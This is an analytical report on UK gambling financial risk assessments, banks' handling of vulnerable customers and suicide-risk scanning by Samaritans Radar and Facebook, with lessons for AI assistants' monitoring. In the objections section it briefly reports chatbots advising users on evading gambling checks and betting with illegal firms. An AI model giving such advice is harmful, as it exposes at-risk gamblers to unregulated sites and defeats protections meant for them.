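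Lenders normally share this data only among themselves, but in December 2023 the credit industry's steering committee allowed agencies to pass limited data to gambling companies about customers who had crossed the threshold. Lenders receive no data on gambling transactions in return, and the assessment doesn't affect a customer's credit score. The Information Commissioner's Office had already confirmed, in a July 2023 letter to the banking trade body UK Finance, that data protection law doesn't prevent lenders from sharing personal information for these checks, provided that they do it transparently and proportionately.

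### Is it an affordability check?

Opponents usually call the assessment an affordability check. Rhodes (2026) rejects the name in *Financial risk assessments pilot* because the assessment doesn't consider income or how much anyone can afford to gamble. It looks for people who are already in financial difficulty or about to be.

Someone on a modest salary who loses £3,000 of savings but pays every bill on time will pass the check, while a well-paid customer with several defaults probably won't. Yet the government, like the critics, had linked the checks to affordability. In its 2023 White Paper, which set out the reforms, it wanted checks that would show whether a customer's gambling was "likely to be unaffordable and harmful".

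Many customers had already been through something closer to an affordability check. Gambling companies often ask for documents such as bank statements, and each has its own approach. Some requests are about money laundering, others about safer gambling or the company's commercial interests. Rhodes complains that the press blamed financial risk assessments for driving customers to illegal sites when no company had acted on one.

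A bank statement can show someone's salary, rent, prescriptions and donations to a political party, while the assessment shows a rating and four facts about debt. The assessment therefore increases privacy for customers who would otherwise have had to send statements, but reduces it for those who would never have been asked. The overall effect depends on how many document requests disappear. The Commission promises to reduce only those that companies make for "socially responsible purposes", and requests under money-laundering rules can continue.

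### What the pilot measured

The pilot began in September 2024 with the largest online gambling companies. They sent details of customers who had crossed high-spending thresholds in the past to one or more of three credit agencies. Each agency then reported the financial risk it would have found on the day the customer crossed the threshold.

The first stage covered inactive customers, with more than 530,000 assessments of about 300,000 accounts. The agencies could match 95% of these to a person, according to the Gambling Commission's *Commission updates on progress of the Financial risk assessments pilot* (2025). The second stage covered active customers, with about 1.7 million assessments of about 860,000 accounts. Rhodes (2025) reports in *Financial risk assessments pilot* that 97% were "frictionless", meaning the agency could complete them without asking the customer for anything. The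 White Paper had predicted 80%.

Fewer than 3% of active accounts should ever need an assessment, which is fewer than 30,000 in a million. If 97% of those go through without documents, about 900 don't, compared with 6,000 under the White Paper's estimate.

Some of the 900 have recently moved to Britain or changed their name. Others couldn't be matched because the gambling company was careless, for example by letting a customer register with an initial instead of a full name. Evans (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission warns poor ID checks undermined FRA pilot scheme* that the Commission warned companies about these failures in August. Customers under 25, whom the Commission considers a high-risk group, were also harder to match.

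The 97% measures how often the agencies could find the right person, not how often they gave an accurate picture of that person's finances. It includes the 3% or so of assessments that produced a "thin file", with little information about the customer and nothing adverse. The Commission counts these customers as showing no financial risk. Some may never have borrowed, but others may have debts the agencies can't see, such as thousands owed to their parents.

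The agencies also rated the same customers differently. Some of them use data from sectors that others don't cover, and each has its own rating system. According to the law firm Harris Hagan, for example, a green rating meant different things at different agencies. Rhodes replies that when agencies disagree, most likely one has underestimated a customer's difficulties or they update their records at different times. She also points out that gambling companies' existing methods are even less consistent.

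If she is right, the disagreements produce more false negatives than false positives. That is reassuring for customers worried about being wrongly flagged, but less so for the families of people the checks miss. The disagreements also mean that two customers with the same debts can be treated differently because their betting sites use different agencies.

Customers assessed in the pilot were more likely than most people to have money problems. Depending on the company, they were two to four times as likely as the agencies' comparison populations to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have had a default in the past year. The Commission's updates give these ratios without the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how many of the 30,000 would be in difficulty. If 2% of the comparison population had a default, for example, 4% to 10% of those assessed would have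 one, or between 1,200 and 3,000 people. The agencies would have checked the credit histories of at least 27,000 others and found no default.

A default also doesn't prove that gambling is the problem, since it may have followed a divorce or redundancy. But someone who has defaulted on a loan and still deposits £1,000 in a day has a good chance of needing help, and seems like someone who shouldn't be sent a free-bet offer. The assessment is much better suited to identifying who shouldn't get these offers than to diagnosing a gambling disorder.

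### What it couldn't show

The Commission says the pilot affected no consumers, meaning that nobody had an account restricted or received a call because of it. But credit agencies still received customers' details and assessed their finances. If privacy is control over one's information, these customers lost some privacy.

No company acted on the results, so the pilot couldn't show whether the assessments prevent harm. Nobody knows whether the customers with defaults would have accepted a deposit limit, ignored the advice or moved to another site. To find out, companies would have had to contact some of them and compare their outcomes with those of similar customers they didn't contact.

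The government's main evaluation of its gambling reforms won't provide evidence on the assessments soon. The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) is carrying it out, and it covers only measures already in force, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026). NatCen also advised on the pilot's methods. The Gambling Commission's *Evaluation of Affordability Checks* shows that the Commission refused a freedom of information request for NatCen's reports on the pilot and more than three years of correspondence because of the work involved. The request was so broad that the refusal isn't evidence that the Commission is hiding anything, but it left outsiders without the reports.

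### The decision of July 2026

On 7 July 2026 the Gambling Commission decided to introduce financial risk assessments in stages. Its *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) gives the thresholds, all measured in net deposits.

| Stage | Customers aged 25 and over | High-risk groups, such as under-25s |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Over £5,000 in 24 hours | Over £2,500 in 24 hours |
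| Interim stages | Not yet set | Not yet set |
| Final stage | Over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | Over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

Stage 1 applies only to the largest companies. It would reach only customers who exceed £5,000 in a day, who make up fewer than 0.5% of the total. It will miss anyone who loses £900 every day for a month, at least until the 90-day threshold comes in. Companies still have to rely on their other indicators to identify these customers.

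Companies may carry out an assessment only at the appropriate time and for regulatory purposes, and may not use the results commercially. The ban on commercial use is important because a bookmaker could use a clean result to decide whom to invite to a VIP scheme, such as a customer who has just deposited £5,000 and has no serious debts. The Commission can punish a company that breaks the rule, but from outside the company it may be hard to tell whether a credit result or the customer's spending prompted an invitation.

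During the early stages, the Commission won't take enforcement action against a company that fails to act after an assessment, as long as the company meets its existing obligations. The Commission doesn't want companies to panic and close accounts. It has reason to worry, since Webster and Sutcliffe found that some companies' automated responses to a single court judgment risked causing customers unnecessary trouble. Such a judgment can concern a small or disputed bill, and Webster and Sutcliffe reminded companies that they don't have to stop an account because of one.

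Under the new rule, a customer can lose some privacy and get no help in return. A company could obtain a report showing several defaults, do nothing, and face no penalty. That may be tolerable for a few months while companies learn what to do, but it would be hard to justify permanently.

Stage 1 still had no start date on 17 November, when Tupikova (2026) reported in *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* that the Commission had promised to confirm the timetable at the end of the year. The Commission had just set up one group to work on delivery and another on credit information, according to *UKGC Sets Up Two Groups For Financial Risk Checks* (2026), and hadn't yet published its formal response to the consultation. In July it had told a parliamentary committee that the response would contain the full dataset, evidence and methodology, according to a summary in Beyond the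 Vote's *Letter from the Acting Chief Executive of the Gambling Commission* (2026).

### Objections, and who makes them

The Betting and Gaming Council, which represents bookmakers, wants people who bet safely to be able to carry on "without unnecessary intrusion or friction", as quoted in Racing Post's *Frictionless affordability checks pilot shows potential for 'confusion'*. The council supports checks on customers who show signs of financial vulnerability. Ministers reply that the assessments won't be intrusive. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, the government says that 3% of accounts would need an assessment, and that 97% of assessments would take seconds and not interrupt the customer.

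Only the first of those figures has much bearing on privacy. A check that takes seconds is convenient, but convenience is a poor measure of intrusion, because customers can't object to surveillance they never notice. The government has a stronger reply in the limits on the data, which allow a bookmaker to learn that a customer has defaulted on a debt but not what medicine they have been prescribed.

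Another objection is that checks will push customers to illegal sites, which offer them no protection. The British Horseracing Authority, which governs the sport, says this has happened in other countries with similar policies. In *Astonishing and unacceptable*, the Racing Post reports that it found mainstream AI chatbots giving advice on how to avoid the checks and bet with illegal firms. Rhodes replies that requests for documents already drive people away, so replacing those requests should help, and that the risk is lower if companies respond proportionately.

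Both sides are guessing, because no customer has yet faced the consequences of an assessment, but the worry that customers will move to offshore sites is reasonable. A company's own figures could look better after its most troubled customers left, since deposits from people in debt would fall whether they had stopped gambling or moved to a site in Curaçao. An AI assistant's figures could improve in the same way if troubled users stopped confiding in it.

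Racing receives money from bookmakers through a levy, and the Racing Post reports an estimate that the checks could cost the sport £250 million over five years. The Commission accepts that the gambling industry's revenue will fall, because high spenders provide a significant share of it. But Rhodes expects the reduction to come mainly from high spenders in financial difficulties.

If so, part of racing's loss is money that people needed for their debts, and the policy is meant to protect them from losing it. The loss is harder to defend if it comes from solvent customers who leave because they resent the checks. The £250 million figure does not show how much of each kind of loss to expect.

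The bookmakers and the racing industry have a commercial interest in opposing the assessments, because even a check that worked perfectly would reduce spending by some of their best customers. However, the Commission itself reported the inconsistent data they complain about. Some critics without a commercial stake, including people who had experienced gambling harm and academics, told the Commission that its proposals were too weak. They wanted lower thresholds, checks on every customer, or a third party to run the process.

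### The adviser who resigned

James Noyes's criticism is harder for the Commission to dismiss because he was an early advocate of affordability checks. Noyes, a senior fellow at the Social Market Foundation think tank, resigned in May 2026 from an advisory group for NatCen's evaluation of the gambling reforms. He resigned because the Commission was preparing to approve the assessments before any meaningful independent evaluation.

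Noyes said that the group had never had a chance to discuss how the checks might change the way customers and companies behave, or whether they would reduce harm. He also objected to the differences between credit agencies and to the use of old spending data to set the thresholds. Inflation pushes more people over a fixed threshold each year. The Commission has since raised the 90-day threshold for people aged 25 and over from the proposed £2,000 to £3,000, but left the 24-hour threshold at £1,000.

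The government replied that the group existed to give NatCen technical advice, not to develop policy. That may explain why its meetings didn't cover the points Noyes wanted to discuss, but the evidence is still missing. Ministers say that nobody can evaluate a measure's real-world effect until it is in force, but Noyes thinks the Commission should wait for an evaluation before introducing it. He still supports the checks if the Commission introduces them with enough care and they cause as little friction as it promised, according to SBC News' *Affordability checks advisor loses hope for constructive dialogue* (2026).

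Stage 1 could help settle this argument. Companies could contact a randomly chosen half of the flagged customers straight away and the other half a few months later, then compare how much the two groups deposit, how many close their accounts and how they are coping with their debts. Since companies don't yet have to act on an assessment, the second group would be no worse off than under the current plan, provided that anyone showing other signs of serious harm still got help at once.

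### Does contacting people help?

There is some good evidence that contacting heavy gamblers about their spending reduces their losses. In a randomised trial that Jonsson and colleagues published in 2019, the Norwegian state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, took customers from its top 0.5% by annual spending, phoned some about how much they had been spending, sent others a letter, and did not contact a control group. Over the next 12 weeks, expected losses (what customers would lose on average, given their stakes) fell by about 29% in the phone group and 15% in the letter group, considerably more than in the control group.

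This is encouraging because the intervention was mild, and nobody had to close an account or tell a relative. A conversation also worked better than a letter, which suggests that how a company approaches customers matters as well as how it finds them.

But Norsk Tipping chose these customers by their spending, without looking at their credit files. The trial therefore supports calling people who lose large sums, but doesn't show that a company needs to know about their debts first. The case for buying credit data is weaker if a call helps most of these people, but if calls mainly annoy those who can afford their losses, the data could help companies avoid calling them. British companies could test this by comparing calls based on spending alone with calls based on spending and credit data.

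The Norwegian results also may not fully apply to Britain. A bookmaker with shareholders probably has more to lose than a state company from persuading a customer to spend less. The Norwegian company's records couldn't show how much its customers were losing on foreign sites.

The British evidence on the lighter checks is weaker. Most companies told the Commission that financial vulnerability checks gave them useful information and led them to contact customers earlier. A few mentioned complaints or feared that customers would go elsewhere. The companies were reporting to their own regulator about a rule it had imposed, and their reports don't include any measure of whether customers ended up with less debt.

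### Thresholds and narrow data for assistants

The gambling thresholds use a number that companies already have, the customer's deposit total. That total reveals little beyond how much someone spends, and the company may look at more sensitive information only when the total is unusually high. An assistant with access to a user's bank account could work the same way. It might add up payments to betting sites and ignore everything else until the monthly total passed a level the user had agreed to.

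A deposit total builds up over time, but suicide risk may be apparent in the first message someone sends, so a provider that wants to catch it has to scan every message. A threshold can still limit what happens after that scan. For example, a provider might require a clear statement in the current conversation before its software searches older ones for warning signs, and a stronger statement before staff can read anything.

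A threshold protects privacy only if it prevents earlier checks as well as requiring later ones. British companies can search public records before a customer reaches £150, and some do, but they are not allowed to request credit data until the customer crosses the higher threshold. An AI provider that promises to review accounts above a certain level of risk, but keeps the right to review any others, has only promised to monitor more.

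Keeping data this narrow is harder for an AI provider. A gambling company never holds the credit file, so the agency can share only the rating and the four facts. An AI provider already has the conversations, but it can limit what its software infers from them and what it passes on, for instance by giving a reviewer the flagged passage instead of two months of chats. OpenAI already does something similar when it alerts a user's trusted contact, by sending only a brief notice.

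There are more ways to keep financial data private, because the bank still holds most of it. If a user wanted protection from gambling losses, the bank could send the assistant a warning without a list of transactions. The bank could instead warn an independent service, which would contact the user itself, much as some people proposed for the gambling checks. That would keep the information away from a company that profits from heavy use, but the service would hold sensitive data about the customers of many companies, and a single leak could expose them all.

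## What have banks' duties to vulnerable customers shown?

A bank can see from its own records that a gambler has missed a mortgage payment, because the mortgage and the bets usually come out of the same account. It can also see when the customer goes overdrawn and whether they are spending at four in the morning. Since 2021, the regulator has given British banks detailed guidance on customers who may be struggling, most of it about getting those customers to speak up. Banks are starting to use software to identify these customers without asking them.

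### What banks must do, and what they needn't

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates British banks, lenders and insurers. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) lists four drivers of vulnerability: health, including addiction and mental illness; life events, such as bereavement, redundancy and domestic abuse; low resilience to financial or emotional shocks; and low capability, such as poor literacy or little confidence with money.

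In February 2020 the FCA estimated that 46% of British adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability, and by October, during the pandemic, its estimate had risen to 53%. The FCA stresses that not all of these people are vulnerable, and it suggests that staff avoid the word "vulnerable" with customers, who may not want the label.

Staff should recognise vulnerability when a customer mentions it, when the customer's file has a relevant note or when the signs are clear. The FCA's examples of signs include missed payments, agitation, mention of medication and phrases such as "I can't read my bill". Staff who notice such a sign should encourage the customer to say more, but the FCA doesn't expect them to "go further than this to proactively identify vulnerability". If the customer clearly doesn't want to talk about it, staff can reasonably stop asking.

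The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, is more demanding. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for all their retail customers, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and monitor whether some groups do worse than others. A bank can't compare outcomes for vulnerable customers with everyone else's unless it has some idea who they are. It could survey a sample without labelling anyone's account, but if it wants to use its own records, it has a reason to search them for signs of vulnerability. The Duty makes it harder for a bank to justify not knowing which customers are vulnerable, though it doesn't require banks to search every customer's transactions.

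### Most people don't tell their bank

In 2024 the FCA reviewed how firms treated vulnerable customers. It collected survey answers from 725 firms, looked more closely at a few dozen, and commissioned a survey of 1,500 consumers. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) reports that only four in ten people with characteristics of vulnerability had told any financial firm about their circumstances, and 19% felt that their provider had encouraged them to.

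Critical Research's *Vulnerability review* (2024), the report on the consumer survey, gives some of the reasons people don't disclose. About a quarter of people in vulnerable circumstances felt uncomfortable explaining their situation to a provider. Of those who felt uncomfortable, 37% were embarrassed, 24% didn't want different treatment and 23% feared a worse deal, according to Financial Reporter's *Just 4 in 10 vulnerable customers disclose needs to financial providers*. Some people kept quiet because they saw no point in telling their provider. One woman hadn't mentioned her heart condition because "it's got nothing to do with them".

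A man whom the researchers call Isaac hid his gambling addiction from his bank because he assumed it would "stop me from gambling", which wasn't how he wanted to deal with it. If his bank finds out from his transactions, it may protect him, but it will also confirm his fear. Users who stop confiding in an AI assistant for fear of what it might set off are in a similar position.

People who do speak up mostly have a good experience. Of those who disclosed, 74% said the provider asked the right questions and 58% said it made changes. A customer with anxiety, whose rent had gone up, now gets a call from the same bank employee every three weeks and feels that someone is looking out for him.

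But banks also fail customers who have already told them about their circumstances, and better detection would not help these customers. A blind customer complained that her providers kept asking her to read out reference numbers. In a case from the FCA's guidance, a customer wrote to tell a debt management firm that they had cancer and had stopped working, but the firm kept collecting unaffordable payments for six months. The 2025 review found call handlers who didn't check the notes on their own systems. Only 29% of the surveyed firms tracked whether customers were referred to extra support or took it up.

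The FCA's *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances* explains that the regulator decided not to change its guidance. In July 2026 it added only a note pointing firms to newer material on the Consumer Duty. Panayi's *FCA spotlights vulnerability in latest Consumer Duty review* reports that a later review, which followed an October 2025 survey of 38 firms, again listed identifying vulnerable customers as an area for improvement.

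### What transactions reveal

*The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes* (Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a bank can learn from payment records without asking its customers. The study used anonymous records from Lloyds Banking Group, Britain's largest retail bank. Its main sample was 102,195 randomly chosen customers who had used their accounts every month in 2018. Of these, 43% had made at least one electronic gambling payment. The median gambler spent £125 over the year, while the top tenth spent more than £1,800 each.

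The researchers compared the share of a customer's monthly spending that went on gambling with the customer's finances a month later. After adjusting for age, gender and income, they found that a ten-percentage-point increase in this share was associated with a 51.5% increase in payday loans and a 97.5% increase in missed mortgage payments. It was also associated with less spending on social activities and more nights awake, which they inferred from purchases between 1am and 5am.

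They also followed 6.5 million customers from 2014. Heavier gamblers were more likely to become unemployed, claim disability payments or die. For 44-year-old women who gambled 30% of their spending, the estimated risk of death was 69 in 10,000, compared with 50 in 10,000 for those who didn't gamble.

None of this establishes that gambling caused the harm. Debt may drive people to gamble, or an illness may lead to both. The records also leave out cash bets and payments through services such as PayPal. (Lloyds funded the research and several of the researchers had worked there, but it had no say in the analysis.)

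A bank can warn people without knowing the cause of their trouble, but it needs to predict who will get into trouble, and the results are less useful for that than they look. The 51.5% increase in payday loans is a rise from 0.97% to 1.47%, so more than 98 in 100 customers who gambled a tenth of their spending had no payday loan.

Heavy gambling can also start suddenly. The researchers identified 2,168 customers who were gambling more than 10% of their spending in the spring of 2015. Six months earlier, 6.9% of them hadn't been gambling at all, and six months later, 4.6% had stopped. A bank that checked once a year would miss some customers who had recently started and keep an outdated label on some who had stopped.

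The researchers even tried to identify divorces, but gave up because the records held too little about marital status. When customers opened their accounts, they agreed through a privacy notice to let their data be used for research. Few of them probably expected someone to count their sleepless nights. The records were anonymous and nobody contacted a customer because of them, but a bank that uses the same patterns to protect people has to link them to named customers.

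### Telling customers that they gamble a lot

Some banks already analyse customers' transactions for signs of gambling harm. In *First line of defence*, a policy note for the charity Money and Mental Health, Clifton and Bond (2025) want every current account provider to do this routinely, with a right for customers to opt out. They list eight signs to look for, including bets straight after payday, at night or from an overdraft, but acknowledge that no combination of signs can predict harm for certain.

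One threshold they suggest comes from guidelines on lower-risk gambling, which advise people to gamble no more than 1% of household income before tax. That is £29 a month on an average salary, but only £4 for someone on the basic rate of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. A single £5 bet would exceed that limit. Clifton and Bond reasonably reply that a bank that waits for missed payments will act only after the damage is done. But a threshold this low would put the poorest customers under the closest scrutiny.

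In one study of people with experience of mental health problems, 91% wanted their bank to do something if their gambling suggested they were struggling. Because of who took part, the figure doesn't represent the general public. In a 2021 poll of online gamblers, 47% thought banks should do more.

Customers can react badly to help they didn't ask for. The Racing Post's *High street bank accused of 'massive overreach' after emailing customers* describes a security worker who got an email from Santander with the subject line "Your gambling activity has been high recently". He had deposited £809 with two bookmakers over the previous month and withdrawn £1,026, so he was £217 up. Another customer pointed out that the bank didn't contact his wife about her spending at Zara. Santander wouldn't disclose its threshold for sending the emails, but said it considered a range of circumstances and wanted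 to offer support, not to stop anyone gambling.

The best evidence on whether such messages work is disappointing. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Financial institutions as harm reducers* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 9,701 Danske Bank customers who had each recently lost more than £150 to gambling within four weeks. One group got a message about free tools for managing gambling, another got a message asking how much they thought they spent, and a control group got no message.

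In both message groups, 64% of people opened the message, but only 57 people in the trial set up a block or spending limit. Compared with the control group, gambling deposits over the next 11 weeks were 1.2% lower in one message group and 3.0% lower in the other. Both differences could easily be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 10% to a small rise.

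The researchers partly blame the set-up process, because customers had to message or phone the bank to get a block or limit. That explanation is plausible, and the process is easy to fix. The way a bank contacts customers may matter too, since phone calls from Norway's state gambling company did reduce losses, although those calls went to the heaviest spenders.

The Behavioural Insights Team also concluded that banks can raise the subject of gambling without causing complaints. Santander's experience suggests that whether customers complain depends on the wording. Danske and Santander both chose whom to contact by looking at customers' gambling, but Danske offered a tool or asked a question, while Santander told people that they had been gambling a lot.

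### Blocks, holds and phone calls

A gambling block is the least intrusive of the stronger measures. The customer switches it on, and the bank then declines card payments to gambling companies. The bank needs to know only the category of the business being paid, and doesn't have to infer anything about the customer's state of mind. By 2024, 81% of firms had a block, according to *Three ways firms can improve the Bank Gambling Block* (Bond, 2025). Monzo, an app-based bank, lets customers commit themselves in advance by choosing a delay of between 24 hours and 364 days before they can switch the block off.

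Monzo reports more than 275,000 active gambling blocks, and fewer than 10% of customers deactivate theirs. On its page about the blocks, it also reports that over half of people who used them had since spent less on gambling or nothing. This doesn't establish that the blocks caused the drop. Finextra's *Researchers use bank data to understand how to reduce gambling related harm* reports that, in an analysis of Monzo's data, average daily gambling spending tripled in the week before customers turned the block on. People turn on a block when their spending is unusually high, and many would probably have spent less afterwards anyway. They can also get round it with cash, a bank transfer, PayPal or an account at another bank.

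Since October 2024, British banks have also had a more forceful option, which is to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This can help someone who is about to send their savings to a romance scammer. It doesn't help someone who is losing their savings to a licensed bookmaker, because those payments aren't fraud.

American brokers can hold money for much longer. FINRA, which oversees them, introduced two rules in 2018. One requires brokers to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact for each retail customer, though the customer can refuse. Being named gives the contact no power over the account, but the broker may call them about possible exploitation or the customer's health.

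The other rule covers customers aged 65 and over, and younger adults who can't protect their interests because of an impairment. If a broker reasonably believes that someone is exploiting such a customer financially, it may hold a suspicious payment for 15 business days while it investigates. It can add 10 days if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the case to the state authorities or a court. A mistaken suspicion could keep a 70-year-old from their own money for 11 weeks. The broker normally has to tell the trusted contact about the hold within two business days, unless it suspects that person.

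The customer picks the person in advance, as with OpenAI's Trusted Contact. In Britain, by contrast, the FCA accepts that a bank may sometimes contact a relative or friend without any formal arrangement, for example if it suspects the customer is being coerced. The bank then has to guess who is safe to call, because the person coercing the customer may well be a relative.

Joint accounts cause similar problems. Their statements show both partners' transactions, although the bank can tell whose card made each payment. If a controlling partner gambles with the other's card, the bank may warn the wrong person. Such a partner might also see Danske's messages, which could appear first as a notification on the phone's home screen.

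### A note on the file

Bridget, the blind customer, would have been better off with a note that staff actually read. The FCA recommends keeping such notes and describes a script for taking them. Staff thank the customer, explain how the firm will use the information, get explicit consent or check that the customer doesn't object, ask what they need to know, and point to sources of help. British law sometimes lets a firm record health data without consent if the purpose is to protect a person's economic well-being.

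A bank can limit what it reveals by recording the help a customer needs instead of the illness. "Send letters in large print" is less sensitive than a diagnosis, though the FCA warns that it can still imply one, in which case it needs the same legal protection. The FCA also wants staff to separate facts from opinions and suggests dating each entry. One energy company agrees a review date with customers whose difficulties should be temporary, and puts a reminder on the account. Without a similar check, a 2021 note that a customer was "struggling after bereavement" may still be on their account in 2026, even if they have recovered.

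The FCA praised firms whose central systems let staff in almost all retail areas see a customer's needs, because customers don't have to repeat painful details. The same system could show a note about a gambling addiction to someone deciding on a loan or an insurance policy. A firm may share data internally only for a purpose compatible with the one it was collected for, but customers can't easily check whether the firm follows this rule.

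Customers have some reason to fear a worse deal. Critical Research found that people in vulnerable circumstances were more likely to report that a firm had turned them down for a product they considered suitable. Notes about customers may not have caused these refusals, since many of these people also have low incomes or existing debts.

It isn't clear that lenders should ignore such notes. In another of the FCA's cases, a lender knew that an elderly woman was vulnerable and phoned her several times about a loan that a broker had sold her at home. She kept changing her mind, and the lender paid out anyway. She turned out to have dementia, and the lender eventually wrote off the loan. Refusing the loan because of a note would have protected her, but a lender could use the same kind of note to refuse another customer a loan that they understand and need. Banning lenders from using notes would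 remove that protection, so a better safeguard is to tell customers when a note has counted against them and let them challenge it.

### From asking to inferring

When a bank invites disclosure, the customer decides what to reveal and can explain it. If the bank infers vulnerability instead, it takes over that decision, and the customer may not know there is anything to explain. The man who was £217 up could have cleared up the matter in one sentence if Santander had asked.

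The FCA has become more favourable to inference. Its guidance doesn't expect staff to search for vulnerability, but in the 2025 review it described using AI to help identify possible signs of vulnerability as good practice. It named no bank and gave no error rates. It also criticised firms that had found no vulnerable customers. In an earlier survey, 49% of firms with retail stockbroking clients had found none. Clifton and Bond report that Lloyds, HSBC UK and Santander have been refining models and thresholds for detecting gambling harm through repeated pilots.

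The same could happen with calls. An employee who hears a customer mention medication can ask whether it affects the help they need, and drop the subject if the customer prefers. But software that analyses recordings could check every call for the FCA's whole list of signs of vulnerability and label the account without asking anyone. Customers who had chosen not to disclose their circumstances would lose the most privacy.

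Accuracy is a different problem here than in detecting suicide risk, because about half of adults have some characteristic of vulnerability. Software that flagged customers at random would be right about half the time, but its flags would be nearly useless, because each could refer to a recent widow, a man who struggles to read or a gambler behind on the rent. To be useful, the software has to make more specific inferences, which are also more sensitive.

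The case for inferring vulnerability is that six in ten vulnerable people don't disclose it, and some of them will lose their homes. But a bank can act on a pattern without labelling the customer as vulnerable. If it notices a customer betting from an overdraft, it can offer them a spending limit in the app, record the limit if they accept, and delete the suspicion if they don't.

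## What happened when platforms, charities and schools scanned for suicide risk?

Organisations were scanning people's words for signs of suicide risk long before ChatGPT existed. Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, tried it on Twitter in 2014 but gave up after nine days, even though its system only sent emails. Facebook began in 2017 and still does it, and thousands of American school districts now use software that does the same. Both Facebook's system and the school software can lead to police visiting someone's home.

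### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans Radar was a free Twitter plug-in that checked the public tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases such as "hate myself", "help me" and "need someone to talk to", according to BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and asked whether they were worried. The charity reasoned that people might miss a friend's tweet and would want a second chance to see it.

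Subscribers had agreed to the checks, but the people they followed hadn't. Nobody told those people they were being checked, and they couldn't find out which of their followers had signed up. Samaritans wrote on its website that all the data was public, "so user privacy is not an issue".

Many people with mental health problems disagreed. They were concerned that people would censor their tweets, which would make Twitter a less safe place to look for support, as Samaritans acknowledges in its own account of the episode. Bullies could also use Radar as easily as friends could. Anyone can follow a public account, so a stalker could have signed up to get an email whenever a former partner seemed to be at a low point.

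The charity suspended Radar on 7 November 2014 and apologised a week later. In March 2015 it closed Radar permanently and deleted the data. Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* (2015) reports that the charity's chief executive conceded Radar was "not the right online tool".

The Information Commissioner's Office had meanwhile investigated, and its letter to the charity appears in full in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), a post on a data protection blog. Samaritans had argued that it wasn't legally responsible for the data passing through Radar. The regulator disagreed, partly because the charity had designed the service and stored flagged tweets along with a count of the flags against each person.

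The regulator also rejected the argument that public tweets raise no privacy problem. A tweet takes on more significance when Samaritans emails it to someone with the suggestion that its writer is having a tough time, especially if the writer is fine. According to press reports, only 4% of alerts were genuine, and the regulator doubted that a system with such a low success rate could be fair. It concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the law, though no complaint indicated that anyone had been harmed.

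Some of Radar's defenders argued that a charity should be free to analyse tweets for a good cause, since companies routinely do it for profit. The Information Rights and Wrongs post *So farewell then #samaritansradar…* replies that a common practice isn't necessarily lawful or ethical. It also argues that Radar did more than search, because it picked out worrying tweets and sent them to a third party without the writer's knowledge.

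Samaritans had spent a year developing Radar with help from academic linguists. The charity also tested the software on a large number of people, but most of them were connected to the project, and many wanted it to succeed. The people whose tweets Radar would check could probably have quickly warned the charity about stalkers.

### Facebook's suicide detection

The software Facebook announced in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) looks for patterns in posts and live videos that suggest someone is thinking about suicide. A trained employee then reviews what it finds, as they would if a friend had reported the post, according to Facebook (2018). The reviewer can show the person helpline numbers and suggest contacting a friend. If the danger seems imminent, Facebook may ask local authorities for a "wellness check", a visit to see whether the person is safe.

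Facebook reported more than 100 of these checks in the first month. In the year to November 2018, it contacted emergency services about 3,500 times, or roughly ten times a day, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). That count excluded cases that began with a report from another user.

The 3,500 reports show only how often Facebook called for help, though its head of safety cited them as a sign of how well the technology was working. The number would rise if the software got better at finding people in danger or if Facebook lowered its threshold. To judge the system, outsiders would need to know how many posts it flagged, how many of those the reviewers dismissed, and what the police found when they arrived.

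Facebook never released that information. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* found no public research on the system's accuracy or effectiveness, and little explanation of what a wellness check involves, including whether the police learn the person's location. The New York Times examined four police reports, which suggested that the system didn't always work as intended (Advisory Board, 2019), but four reports are far too few to estimate an error rate.

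Ian Barnett, a biostatistician, and John Torous, a psychiatrist, argued that Facebook was in effect doing medical research and should meet the same standards, including review by outside experts and informed consent from the people whose data it used, CBS News reports. An engineer who had worked on the system replied in New Atlas that Facebook's staff weren't doctors and weren't trying to make a diagnosis, only to get information to the right people quickly. That answers the charge of practising medicine, but not the request for evidence. The software's accuracy matters just as much to someone the police visit because of it, whether or not Facebook calls its judgement a diagnosis.

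The legal scholar Mason Marks called Facebook's system dangerous and wanted strict regulation and transparency. Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention*, considers it "misguided and alarmist" to regulate the system like medicine, and warns against rejecting a good system because it is imperfect. Toomey has a point, because a rule that delayed the system for years could lead to deaths if the system works. But only Facebook has the records that would show whether it works, so it is reasonable to ask the company to publish them.

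Facebook didn't launch the system in the European Union, because data protection law there restricts the collection of health details. In November 2020 it began using some of the technology there to make posts about suicide and self-harm less visible, and to remove a post automatically if the software rated it very likely to break the rules. Facebook (2020) describes sending posts to reviewers as the next step. For a time, then, software could remove a European's post about self-harm without anyone who might help seeing it. In Britain, Facebook began sending such posts to reviewers in April 2022, after discussions with the health department and the data protection regulator, according to an update to Mosseri's *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (2020). The update describes the EU as the only exception.

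Meta, formerly Facebook, made about 19,000 referrals last year, or over 50 a day. This is more than five times the 2018 figure, though last year's total may include posts that users reported. Nine years after the launch, Meta's *Suicide prevention* still gives no figures for accuracy or outcomes. Its only evidence that the system works is a statement that wellness checks have saved lives, and testimonials from suicide prevention organisations.

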